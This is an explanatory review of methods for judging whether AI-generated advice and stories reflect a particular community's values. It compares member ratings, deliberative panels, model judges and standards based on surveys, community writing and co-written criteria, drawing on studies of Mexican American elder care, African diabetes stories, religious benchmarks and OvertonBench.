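# Judging whether free-form text reflects a particular community's values

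## What does it mean for a text to reflect a community's values?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write advice, essays and stories for people in most parts of the world. Researchers who work on cultural alignment want to know whether such a text fits what a particular community considers important. The community may be a nation, an ethnic group, a congregation or any other group whose members see themselves as sharing a way of life. Fit is hard to measure in free-form text because there is no set of correct answers to score the text against. Researchers have tried three kinds of judge: individual members of the community, groups of members who discuss the text together, and other language models.

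Suppose a daughter in San Antonio, Texas, asks a chatbot how a Mexican American family like hers should look after a mother with dementia, and gets a warm, fluent reply. It suggests cooking her mother caldo de res, playing the boleros she used to dance to, keeping up the evening rosary and having the grandchildren over on Sundays. On the harder question of long-term care, it advises the daughter to protect her career and put her mother's name down for a care home now, before caregiving wears the daughter out.

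The problem with the chatbot's advice is how it orders duties, not the soup or the rosary. In *Advancing Knowledge Translation Through Cultural Adaptation of an Intervention*, White, Shieu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Latino family caregivers, 11 of them Mexican American, whom they found through a San Antonio caregiver programme, community partners and personal referrals. Caregivers described looking after their elders as part of their culture, and one said that Hispanics are "like family first". Another, of Puerto Rican background, said that she and her siblings had agreed never to put their mother in a care home. The caregivers did not read any AI text in the study, but they would probably object to the chatbot's advice.

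### Values apart from customs, style and facts

A value is a conviction about what matters, and it is easiest to see when two things that matter conflict, as the mother's place at home and the daughter's job do. A custom is a practice, and people can keep the same custom for different reasons. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026), a test of health advice, applies this distinction by linking each behavioural norm to the values behind it. In its Afghan material, the norm that a person may hesitate to ask questions rests on two values: respect for authority and hierarchy, and politeness and harmony. Each simulated user either holds a value (+1) or does not (−1), and the average over the values behind a norm determines whether that user follows it (above zero), avoids it (below zero) or is neutral (zero). A user who cares about politeness but not about hierarchy is therefore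 neutral about asking questions.

The scheme allows for members who differ, which is a real improvement on treating a culture as uniform. But it doesn't assign weights to values, and the daughter's problem is how to weigh them. She may value her mother's care and her own health equally in the abstract and still have to decide which to put first on a given night.

Real complaints also show that accommodating a community's customs may not resolve a conflict with its values. Shrestha, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Aging in place or aging out of place?*, interviewed 19 women who care for older relatives in Norway's Pakistani Ahmadiyya community, a small Muslim minority. Several said nursing homes lacked suitable food, prayer, Pakistani television and carers of the same gender. Caregivers also commonly saw choosing a nursing home as abandoning a parent. A manager could fix the menu and the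 television within a month, but that would not address the objection about abandonment.

Style and factual accuracy are also separate from values. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 members of five African communities to judge AI-generated illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. One story presented umxhentso, an AmaXhosa dance, as a food, which is a factual error. Stories for Xichangana readers in Mozambique used the Portuguese gerund so often that they sounded Brazilian, which is a fault of style. A Xichangana reader also objected that nobody wears a hat to a hospital consultation because it shows a lack of respect, an objection that involves both a custom and the value behind it. Any of these faults could lower a story's score for cultural alignment, which was given on a single scale from 0 to 100. A story with Brazilian grammar could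 receive the same score as one that is disrespectful to elders, so a low score does not by itself indicate a fault in values.

A cleaner test compares texts that differ only in the values they express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of two replies to a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. One wishes them strength from their faith, and the other reminds them that healing takes time. Both are kind, fluent and free of factual error, so a reader who prefers one is very probably responding to its values.

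Many evaluations don't examine this. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, call a check "thin" if it stops at recognisable objects and correct details. They take the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a thin description of a wink reports a closing eyelid and a thick one explains what the wink meant. Their evidence comes from workshops on AI images with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, but the distinction also applies to advice. The San Antonio reply would pass any thin check because it mentions caldo and boleros. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CultureConverse*, similarly criticise multiple-choice tests of cultural knowledge. These tests measure recall, whereas people ask chatbots for help with a wedding or a funeral, where a model can fail them by giving "fluent but socially inappropriate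 advice".

### Four things a score can aim at

Even when a rater considers only values, "the community's values" can mean at least four things. A second invented reply to the daughter helps to tell them apart. It says that the family does all the caring and that good children do not bring strangers into the house.

One possible target is the majority view. The San Antonio interviews suggest that the family-only reply comes close to it and the care-home reply does not, although 13 interviews are too few to establish what most members think. Polls can show a clear majority. In the World Values Survey (2024), an international study of people's beliefs, about 75% of some 1,200 respondents in Taiwan in 2019 agreed that children have a duty to take care of an ill parent, and 13% disagreed. In China in 2018, 98% of about 3,000 respondents agreed (World Values Survey, 2023). But the survey question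 doesn't mention any competing concern, so even 98% agreement doesn't settle what a daughter in Chengdu should do if caring for her parent would mean losing her job.

What most people in a community consider normal can also differ from what they want for themselves. About 70% of older Indonesians live in multigenerational households, and living with one's children is the accepted norm. In *‘I Do Not Want to Depend Too Much on My Children’*, Hanum, Newcombe and colleagues (2026) told 20 older Indonesians, all living with an adult child, about a fictional Mr Mamat who wishes that one of his children would move back home. Thirteen would not give priority to living together, often because they did not want to become a burden, while six favoured it and one could not decide. The sample is small and self-selected, but it is enough to show that a text can describe the norm correctly and still misjudge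 what the people living under it prefer.

A score can instead target the range of views in a community, including minority views. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to pick their favourite among prepared replies to everyday prompts. Within every country, people differed widely on whether they preferred traditional or secular replies, and on whether they preferred replies that stressed security or self-expression. When 21 language models answered the same prompts freely in English, nearly all their answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side, which matched only 41% of the human preference scores. A single reply can seldom cover the range without an explicit statement that families differ, so this target suits a batch of replies better than a single one. Whoever sets the target must also decide whether a minority view only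 needs to appear or should appear about as often as members hold it. The family-only reply leaves out people like one of the caregivers who advised the researchers in the San Antonio study. She visited her aunt in a nursing home every day and helped with her care.

She sat on a council of five caregivers whose work bears on another target, what a community's members would endorse after reflection. The council met monthly with White and colleagues for nine months and reviewed a training course for dementia caregivers module by module. Its members named *familismo* (strong family loyalty) and *respeto* (respect for one's elders) as core values. They also asked for more material on caregivers' own health, on accepting outside support and on palliative and hospice care, because people who see care as a duty tend to neglect themselves. The family-only reply fails by that standard, although it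 is close to what interviewees said about refusing outside help. The care-home reply also fails, because the council still held to the duty of care and was looking for ways to fulfil it without burning out. However, all five members had come through a caregiver support programme and three had already taken the course under review, so their conclusions may owe as much to the programme as to reflection.

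The remaining target is recognition, meaning whether members would take the text for the work of one of their own. An AmaXhosa reader in the study by Ochieng and colleagues dismissed one tale as "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". Nothing in such stories was obviously wrong, but readers still did not see themselves in them. Style counts again when the target is recognition. The family-only reply may rank duties much as many San Antonio caregivers do and still sound like a hospital leaflet. Conversely, the woman with an aunt in a nursing home could write a warm defence of a good nursing home, and her neighbours might immediately recognise her as one of them while disagreeing with every line. Two studies can correctly give the same reply opposite scores if one measures fit with the majority view and the other measures recognition.

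### Why a questionnaire does not settle it

An easier method, which avoids reading free-form text, is to give the model a questionnaire that people also fill in and compare the answers. Much early work did this. In 2023, Yong Cao and colleagues gave ChatGPT a 24-item values questionnaire in five languages. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's answers were strongly individualist in every language.

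The method assumes that a model's choice among fixed options predicts what it will write when nobody supplies the options. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested this assumption on five small models. They inferred each model's value preferences from short reactions and from long answers with varying numbers of arguments, and found only a weak correlation between the two. Preferences inferred from long answers of different lengths also correlated weakly with each other. This suggests that free text may not reveal a model's "real" values, and that a good score for a three-argument answer may not hold for a longer one. All five models had between seven and nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026 have, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown.

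Researchers also disagree about how fixed options change the answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural value orientation, collects the conflicting results. In one study, models' choices became more random once the researchers corrected for the order and labelling of the options. Another found that cultural alignment effects were stronger without the options, and a third found the two formats fairly consistent. The most telling evidence may be a spot check on an older benchmark, CDEval, in which five of the six answers that GPT-4 wrote freely were balanced and leaned to neither pole, whereas a forced choice would have recorded a side each time.

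Free text poses an added difficulty because someone must turn it into a score. According to *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, either-or options oversimplify the dilemma, while open answers are hard to score consistently. *D2VBench* therefore maps open answers onto multiple-choice options, which makes scoring more consistent but may still oversimplify the dilemma.

Jeripity Venkata directly scored the free-form advice that three leading models gave users from ten countries on ten personal dilemmas. Across 840 replies, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist, on a five-point scale, than World Values Survey results would predict. In one dilemma, which closely resembles the San Antonio case, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad while ageing parents struggle at home. The study compared the advice on this dilemma with a survey item on obedience,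 although the survey has an item on children's duty to their parents. Two language models did the scoring, and nobody from the ten societies read the advice. The result is decent evidence that models lean towards individualism, but only Indian and Nigerian readers could have said whether an Indian or Nigerian eldest child would reject the advice.

### Three ways of scoring a text

The *generator* is the language model that wrote the text. A *rater* is a person or machine that scores the text, usually using a *rubric*, which is a set of written criteria with a scale. For instance, the lowest score on Ochieng and colleagues' rubric is for a story with no recognisable cultural relevance, and the highest is for one that is relevant, coherent and authentic.

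In a *member rating*, someone who belongs to the community reads the text alone and scores it. Each rater in the African study scored stories about their own community and marked the words and image regions that influenced their scores. Member ratings are the most direct evidence of how members react to a text. They are slow to collect and depend heavily on which members take part. They also record first reactions, so they measure recognition more than reflection.

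A *deliberative panel* brings members together to discuss texts, and the reasons for their judgements, before or while they judge. After the individual scoring, Ochieng and colleagues held three sessions of about two hours with each community. One session covered stories on which members had disagreed, and members could keep or change their views. Panels come closest to the reflective target, but they cost the most per text, and a confident speaker can sway a small group.

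A *model judge* is a language model that scores another model's text. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to place the output of 21 generators, having it decide which of two replies better fitted a given value. On replies that were already labeled, it was right 80 to 91% of the time, depending on language and value. A model judge can read thousands of texts in an afternoon, but it has no experience of caring for a parent, and it may have learned about San Antonio from much the same text as the generator did.

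### Reliability, validity and the level of a score

Two terms from psychological testing apply to all three methods. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes *reliability* as the consistency of results across time, contexts and raters, and *validity* as whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture. For texts, reliability means that repeated scoring gives the same result, and separate coefficients measure how much different raters agree beyond chance. Validity is the extent to which various kinds of evidence support reading the score as fidelity to the community's values. A judge that only counted Spanish words would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because it would give the care-home reply high marks whatever values the reply reflected.

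Ye and colleagues also ask whether a word like "values" means the same thing for a language model as for a person. Scoring texts avoids most of this problem. For example, the care-home reply puts the career ahead of keeping the mother at home, whether or not anything inside the model cares about careers.

A judge can also rank texts correctly while misjudging how good each one is. Suppose members give three replies 20, 30 and 40 points out of 100, and a model judge gives them 60, 70 and 80. The judge ranks the replies exactly as members do, and its scores correlate perfectly with theirs because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation. The 40-point gap is the judge's *score bias*. This bias does little harm when someone only wants to pick the best of three drafts, but it does a lot of harm when they publish every draft that scores above 60.

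Ochieng and colleagues found a gap of about this size. Their Xichangana readers gave the stories 24.5 points on average, while five model judges scored the same stories in the 60s. The judges ranked the stories only moderately well, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51, but a better ranking would not have closed the gap. With a pass mark of 60, a publisher relying on the judges would have released stories that the community scored below 30 on average.

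## What is the text compared with?

A score also depends on the standard the judge compares the text with. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026), Skytland, Parsons and colleagues tested 20 leading models on 807 questions about health, money, relationships, faith and other parts of a good life. They work with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. Model judges scored the answers both by criteria meant to suit people of many worldviews and by Christian criteria. With the same questions and arithmetic, scores were about 17 points out of 100 lower overall under the Christian criteria, and 31 points lower on faith and spirituality.

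Researchers who score free text usually compare it with survey answers, the community's own writing, or criteria they draw up with community members.

### Survey answers as target scores

Survey data are attractive because they already exist and cover whole countries. World Values Survey interviewers read the same questions, word for word, to a representative sample of each country's population. People who never post online or volunteer for studies therefore count as much as those who do, and researchers can compare countries such as India and Japan.

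Jeripity Venkata's audit of individualism in AI advice turns these answers into target scores, or anchors. The audit matches each of its ten dilemmas to one survey item, takes a country's average answer and stretches it onto a scale from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist):

anchor = 1 + 4 × (country average − lowest possible answer) ÷ (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

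For example, on an item with answers from 1 to 4, an average of 1.81 becomes an anchor of 2.08. Two model judges rate a reply on the same scale as the anchor, and the gap is their average rating minus the anchor.

Jeripity Venkata works through the case of a woman who married six months ago. Her husband and both families want her to give up a career she wants to keep. India's anchor is 2.08, so advice rated 3.9 has a gap of 3.9 − 2.08 = +1.82, which means it is more individualist than expected from the survey.

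The example conflicts with the audit's own table of anchors, where India's value for this dilemma is 1.00. That would make the gap +2.90. The figure of 2.08 is India's average over all five survey items in the audit. Only one of those items, on the importance of religion, matches its label. The audit labels Q75 as gender roles, but in the World Values Survey questionnaire and the survey's data file for Germany, Q75 is about confidence in universities. Q71, which the audit labels as authority, is about confidence in the government. If only the item numbers are wrong, the anchors may still be right. Otherwise, the audit compared advice about a wife's career with confidence in universities. Another researcher could check this using the public data.

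Anchors at the ends of the scale cause a separate problem. Japan's anchor is 5.00 on the items labelled religion and divorce, which together cover four of the ten dilemmas. A national average can reach the end of an answer scale only if every respondent gives the most extreme answer, which is hard to believe of Japan. Perhaps the calculation instead stretched the range between the lowest and highest countries to fill the scale. Either way, no advice can score above 5, so the gap for a Japanese user on those four dilemmas can only be zero or negative. Nigeria's anchors on the same four are 1.00 or 1.09, so its gap is almost certain to be positive. The audit's most striking results are for these two countries. Nigeria has the largest individualist gap (+1.85), and Japan is the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the survey (−0.43). Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese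 result to outdated stereotypes in the models' training data, but the scale alone would produce some of it.

One judge's ratings of the advice averaged about 4 on a scale where 3 means balanced, so the lean towards individualism doesn't depend on the anchors, although the size of the gap does.

Even a correct survey item may not measure the values reflected in a piece of advice, because a general statement leaves out what a particular person has at stake, as with the duty to care for ill parents. A father in Lucknow might agree with the survey's statement that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, but still tell his daughter to keep her job.

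It can also be unclear which item a dilemma belongs to. Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o independently match the ten dilemmas to the same five items, and its matches differed from the audit's on three of them. One was about an arranged marriage, which the audit matched to divorce and GPT-4o matched to obedience. For a German user, the divorce item gives an anchor of 2.35 and the obedience item gives 5.00. That choice moves the gap by 2.65 points, more than three times the average gap in the study.

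Averages also hide disagreement. If half a country strongly supports the wife's career and the other half strongly opposes it, the anchor is 3. A reply that avoids taking sides also scores 3, so the audit would record a perfect match with a view that nobody in the country holds. Survey anchors can help show which way a model leans across many countries and dilemmas, but they are too coarse for scoring a single reply.

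### The community's own writing

When a text is compared with the community's own writing, both sides are texts, so nobody has to match a dilemma to a survey item. The community's writing also preserves its tone, vocabulary and choice of subjects.

An early framework of this kind comes from Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*. They collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting, body image and eating disorders, and grouped the users by who retweeted whom. This gave them six communities, including one that promotes eating disorders and one that opposes diet culture. They trained a copy of the Llama 3 model on up to 10,000 tweets from each community, had it write new tweets, and compared these with the real ones in four respects:

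- **Authenticity.** A classifier guessed which community a generated tweet came from. A specialist in eating disorders on social media also compared pairs of generated tweets, and in 248 of 300 pairs found the trained model's tweet closer to the community than one from an untrained model that had only seen sample tweets.
- **Emotional tone.** Software estimated the mix of eleven emotions, such as anger, joy and fear, in the real and generated tweets.
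- **Toxicity.** Other software rated each tweet's hostility from 0 to 1.
- **Harm.** Two specialists marked tweets that promoted unhealthy dieting or treated bodies as objects.

The trained models came closer to the real tweets on most of these comparisons. By this standard, a harmful tweet is faithful if the community writes harmful tweets. The standard suits researchers who want an accurate imitation to study, but it is a poor way to judge a chatbot's advice, since members of a group that promotes eating disorders might, on reflection, want a chatbot to tell them something quite different from what the group tweets.

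Chu and colleagues then gave the trained models a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen people for eating disorders. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers used the majority answer. On concern about body image, the model of the community that promotes eating disorders scored 45.0, the model of a keto diet community 33.3, and the model of the community that opposes diet culture 13.3. The order is plausible, but no community members took the questionnaire, so there were no human scores to check it against.

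The tweets and the test both concern a community's general character, but Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, asked whether models could also reproduce a community's reaction to a particular event. They chose 207 Reddit communities and 2,194 posts from 2020 that linked to news about covid. They took up to five of the top-voted direct replies to each post as the community's reaction, for a total of 9,947 replies. Two versions of Google's Gemini then wrote one comment on each post under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the news article. In the second, they also saw the community's name. In the third, they also saw the community's description of itself and had to reason step by step. GPT-5 labelled the tone of every real and generated comment, and the researchers used these labels to classify each comment's attitude as positive, negative or neutral.

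Over all of a community's posts together, information about the community helped. The models became better at ranking communities from more negative to more positive, and at reproducing how varied each one's tone was. Post by post, most of the gain disappeared:

| Model and information given | Attitude matches | Tone matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, article only | 63% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with community name | 62% | 35% |
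| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with name, description and reasoning | 60% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, article only | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with community name | 63% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with name, description and reasoning | 62% | 31% |

About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic. The models' comments were sarcastic 35 to 37% of the time when the models were given only the article, and about 22% of the time when they were given the full information. But the tone of their comments matched the real comments on individual posts no more often with the full information than with the article alone, and they were often sarcastic about different news than the community was.

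The 63% result for attitude is not far below the human one. Even the most popular real comment matched the community's attitude on only 68% of posts, because commenters disagree with one another. Tone seems to leave much more room for improvement, but the study lacks a fair human comparison for it. The most popular comment gets a perfect score for tone because it is one of the comments that make up the standard, and Wen and colleagues do not report how often one member's tone would match the others'.

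People scoring advice can't infer from a good overall profile that any single text reflects the community's values. A generator could write a thousand replies about elder care with the right overall mix of family duty and self-care and still give the daughter in San Antonio the wrong reply.

People who post are also only part of the community. Wen and colleagues used comments that other users had voted up, which tends to remove unpopular views. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that approximating a community's behaviour leaves out members in a minority. Many members never post publicly, and a woman who is up at night with her mother is probably one of them.

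### Criteria written with the community

Researchers can ask people what a good answer would be, instead of inferring what they want from what they have written. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) does this for health chatbots in India, using a procedure called Samiksha.

The researchers began by interviewing five civil society organisations that work on health with local communities. Four of the five had already deployed chatbots. The interviews covered what people want to know and what safe and useful answers look like. The researchers used their notes to define eight topics, such as reproductive health and care for older relatives, and added a category for everything else.

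Fifteen paid data workers, five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then wrote 810 test questions that they would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. Many of the questions involve family authority as much as medicine. One worker asked what to do when older women at home want a newborn breastfed immediately but the hospital's doctors prevent it, a question that an outsider writing a medical test might not have thought of.

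Finally, three models answered the questions and 23 native speakers judged the answers. Twelve of these speakers had also worked on the questions. They marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy, and completeness without padding. They also compared answers in pairs and chose the one they preferred. For both tasks they recorded a spoken explanation. They had no reference answers, because Hamna and colleagues argue that such open questions have no single correct answer and that writing a reference answer would risk bringing back the institutional bias they wanted to avoid.

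The community had more control over the questions than over the criteria. The organisations had asked for answers that consider a user's family and social situation and that begin by finding out missing details. Neither request became a criterion of its own, because the researchers reduced the advice to four criteria that non-experts could apply to a single reply. This is understandable, but the reply that recommends a care home to the San Antonio daughter could get a yes on all four. Only the free choice between two answers clearly let raters mark an answer down for its values, and one would have to go through the spoken explanations to know whether they did.

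Researchers also have to make decisions when they consult a community. One organisation favoured reassurance, even if it was slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. The researchers' examples influenced the workers' questions, and several workers wrote about rat bites after seeing a sample question about snakebite. Although the workers were real chatbot users, they were all between 19 and 36, which matters when the topic is care for older people.

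### Whose expectations does AllFaith measure?

AllFaith is a benchmark from a consortium of four religious universities in the United States: Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva. Consortium partners supplied some of the questions, but the standard the text is compared with came from a poll of the general public.

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, started with 343 questions to which religion might be relevant, such as how to save a marriage after infidelity. They took 205 from real ChatGPT conversations and 138 from religious and academic contributors, including 60 from Latter-day Saint materials. They then asked 1,125 US adults to rate ten questions each. Respondents imagined each question coming up between two ordinary people and rated, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), whether they would expect an answer to refer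 to religious ideas, practices or leaders.

The final benchmark consists of the 150 questions on which people's expectations and the models' answers differed most. A model judge gives full credit to any answer that mentions religion. On average, 27 models mentioned religion in about 8% of their answers.

That figure can't be used to estimate how often models mention religion in everyday ethical advice, because the researchers selected the questions for the size of the mismatch. The public's expectations were also milder than the publicity implied. The average rating was around 3, which means "maybe", although BYU reported in a news release that most people expect religious perspectives in answers to ethical questions. Respondents were also rating a conversation between two people, and someone who expects a neighbour to mention prayer may not want a chatbot to.

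More importantly, these expectations come from a sample of US adults in general. About 22% were Catholic, 18% described their religion as "nothing in particular", and the more religious respondents expected more religion. Their average is a reasonable standard for how the American public thinks people talk, but it is not a standard for Orthodox Jews or Latter-day Saints, even though Jewish and Latter-day Saint contributors wrote some of the questions. The rubric can't make up for this, because an answer that refers a Jewish widow to a bishop gets full credit. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that they measure whether religion appears, not whether the answer treats it well.

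The consortium's study of advice on conversion, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), compares how models treat people joining a religion with how they treat people leaving it. A simulated user told each of 20 models that they had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. The study used 14 religious categories, including atheist and agnostic, which gave 182 ordered pairs and 3,640 replies in total. GPT-5.4 rated each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

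Every model treated some religions more favourably than others. On average, the models favoured joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths over leaving them, while nearly all discouraged joining the Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged leaving. By this standard, a model that discouraged every conversion would do as well as one that encouraged them all, provided both treated all religions alike.

Symmetry is a standard of fairness between communities, and a perfectly symmetrical model could still misrepresent all of them. Israelsen and colleagues point out that some religions do not accept new members, so discouraging a would-be convert may be accurate. Members of a religion that does seek converts might find the same caution offensive. The study can show that a model treats religions differently, but members or clergy would have to judge whether the advice about their own religion was right.

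### Who has the authority to write the standard?

*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a tradition's texts as the authority for judging advice. It contains 555 dilemmas for users from seven religious traditions and one secular one. Each dilemma comes with passages from respected texts and a statement of the direction that faithful advice should take. A language model drafted this material under human direction, and expert reviewers have audited it for three of the eight traditions.

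The standard for judging advice is the user's tradition as set out in its texts, "not the user's approximation of it". In one dilemma, a practising Catholic must help decide whether a dying father should have medical assistance in dying. Advice that endorses it scores −1, the lowest mark, however eloquent the advice is. Advice that only states that the Church forbids euthanasia, without mentioning palliative care or supporting the family, scores 0 at best. These scores would stand even if most members of a parish disagreed with them.

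Researchers who compare a text with a community's own writings still have to choose between its factions. Kadous and colleagues compared advice drawn from the texts of seven Protestant traditions and found that it agreed on 78% of the questions. They built the Protestant standard from those questions, except for two that would have divided mainline and evangelical churches. The resulting standard is fair to both groups, but it can't be used to test a model on the questions that divide them.

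Who has the authority to judge a text should depend on what the text is for. If a chatbot claims to explain Catholic teaching, the standard should be the Catechism and the judgment of people trained in it. If it advises a Catholic family on how to share the care of a mother with dementia, people who have lived with such decisions have at least as good a claim to judge the advice, and the clergy have no obvious right to overrule them. A national poll is the weakest standard in both cases, though it would be the best one for a text that describes what the country thinks. Researchers also face the problem of which members should speak for a community whenever they recruit raters.

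A standard goes out of date no matter who writes it. The World Values Survey answers in Jeripity Venkata's audit date from 2017 to 2022, while the models date from 2025 and 2026. The Reddit comments in CARE all come from the first year of a pandemic, when people may have been unusually angry or frightened. Even old religious traditions still add new texts. The standard for the Catholic dilemma cites both the Catechism and *Samaritanus Bonus*, a 2020 Vatican letter on care of the dying.

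Kadous and colleagues deal with this by freezing a dated version of their material, so every score refers to the standard as of 4 September 2026. Hamna and colleagues plan to return to civil society organisations regularly for new topics and criteria. Regular revision keeps a standard closer to the community, but it makes scores from different years harder to compare, because a model's score may change when only the criteria have changed.

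## How do community members rate a text, and who counts as a member?

Members' ratings depend on what a researcher asks them. For example, a Mexican American Catholic nurse in San Antonio might read the chatbot's family-only reply, which rejects outside help. If asked whether the reply represents her own view, she would say no, because she chose a good nursing home for her mother's last years. If asked whether her community would accept it, she would think of her aunts and say yes. If asked whether one of them wrote it, she would doubt it, because it sounds like a hospital leaflet.

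The same reader has given the same text low scores for representation and recognition but a high score for acceptance. Researchers have mostly asked members only one of these questions at a time, so the meaning of a published score depends on which question members answered.

### Does this represent my view?

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,208 people in the United States how far chatbot answers represented their own views. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. They named the resulting test OvertonBench, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that people in a society treat as reasonable.

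Of the 60 questions, 15 were political. The other 45 covered subjects such as family, work and religion, for example whether children should look after their parents in old age. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 answered all 60. Each participant received three random questions and wrote a short statement of their own view on each. They then read the eight answers to each question in random order and rated how far each answer represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Finally, they voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other people. Participants gave 28,992 ratings of the models' answers, with about 60 people rating the answers to each question.

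The votes showed which views there were. An algorithm grouped participants who had voted alike, and chose the number of groups separately for each question. The researchers therefore didn't have to list the possible views in advance, or assume that people of the same party or race think alike. An answer covers a view if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4. For each question,

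coverage = number of views covered ÷ number of views found

and a model's score is its average coverage over all the questions.

The algorithm found six views on whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them: that laws should be stricter, which about 61% of participants believed, and a mixed position that about 5% held. Its coverage was therefore 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate coverage with each view weighted by the number of people who hold it, which gives o4-mini a score of about 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six views.

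Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' scores across all 60 questions were between 0.35 and 0.41. Even combined, the eight models' answers covered only 69% of the views.

These scores are low partly because the algorithm counts every view equally, however many people hold it. On a question about Russia as an ally, it found eight views. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four, so both had a coverage of 0.5. But 86% of participants held one of the four views Llama covered, and only 7% held one of the four Claude covered. With about 60 participants, 7% is four people, so only one person held each view that Claude covered. Poole-Dayan and colleagues borrow a definition that counts an answer as reasonable if it has some evidence behind it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A view held by one participant doesn't meet the second condition, and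 the algorithm doesn't check the first.

The weighted score largely avoids this problem, but seven of the eight models scored below 0.52, which is what they would have scored by covering only the most common view on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who hold the same view often disagree about whether a text represents it. The pass mark also favours small groups, since a view with one holder needs a single rating of 4, while a view with 40 holders needs an average of 4 across all 40. If five people who share a view rate an answer 5, 5, 5, 3 and 1, three of them feel fully represented, but the average is 3.8, so the view counts as missing.

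It is also unclear whether the groups are real. Participants agreed with 85% of the statements by people in their own group and 49% of the statements by others. Some difference was bound to appear because the algorithm had used the same votes to form the groups, though Poole-Dayan and colleagues take the difference as strong evidence that the groups reflect distinct views. A better test would be whether the groups also predict votes that the algorithm has not seen.

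Even so, this is the best available design for testing whether a text represents the range of views in a community. Researchers in San Antonio could have caregivers write and vote on statements about care, then check whether each group thinks the chatbot's reply represents its views. Unlike a single average score, the results would show which members the reply leaves out.

Representation also differs from fairness, because a bland answer can seem fair to everyone and still leave most people feeling unrepresented. Another research team had asked Americans which of two answers to a political question leaned more towards one party. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared those judgments with their own results for seven models, and found that the models with more neutral-sounding answers tended to cover fewer views. For example, o4-mini covered the most views on the political questions but ranked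 as the second most slanted model in the other study. The correlation was only −0.41, however, and seven models are too few to establish a pattern.

### Would my community accept this?

A member who is asked whether a text reflects their community's values answers for other people as well. Ochieng and colleagues came close to asking this question in their study of AI-generated stories about living with diabetes. Their 19 "culture representatives" judged stories on behalf of five communities: the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the Hausa of Nigeria, the AmaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana of Mozambique.

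Seven models wrote 199 stories, about 40 for each community. GPT-4.1 generated the characters, each with 28 attributes such as religion, occupation and access to a clinic. In every story, a character deals with an everyday problem, such as whether someone with diabetes can still enjoy traditional foods. Each story has four short paragraphs, each with an image.

Before the study, the representatives practised on 20 stories for a week and then met to discuss where they had agreed and differed. This probably made their scores more consistent, but it may also have made them less independent. They then judged the stories alone. They said whether each paragraph and image felt connected to their community. They sorted the words and image regions they had marked into categories, such as food or forms of address, and noted whether each detail fitted the community and how much it mattered. Finally,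 they scored each story as a whole on the 0-to-100 scale. For example, a score of 21 to 40 meant that a story had some weakly integrated cultural details, and 61 to 80 meant that most details were meaningfully included.

From later discussions with the representatives, the researchers identified eight ways in which stories went wrong:

| Fault | What happens | Example or typical form |
|---|---|---|
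| Substitution | Details come from another community | *Sadza*, a Zimbabwean food, in Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa stories |
| Norm violation | A character breaks the community's rules of conduct | A patient wearing a hat to a hospital consultation |
| Omission | Nothing is clearly wrong, but expected details are missing | A story that a Luo reader called "not grounded culturally" |
| Forced insertion | A correct detail has no role in the story | A Kikuyu name that felt "thrown in" |
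| Register conflation | The language variety, tone or form of address is wrong | Brazilian-sounding Portuguese in Mozambique |
| Cross-modal inconsistency | Text and image contradict each other | A paragraph and an image with different settings |
| Stereotyping | The story or image reduces people to a few tropes | The same narrow visual clichés in story after story |
| Hallucination | The model invents a practice or gives a real word a false meaning | Advice to boil *tuwo shinkafa* "instead of frying", though Hausa readers would never fry it |

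Only norm violation always concerns values directly. Stereotyping sometimes does, for instance when a story makes every daughter obedient. Most of the other faults are mistakes of fact or style, and a model could avoid all of them and still give advice that the community rejects.

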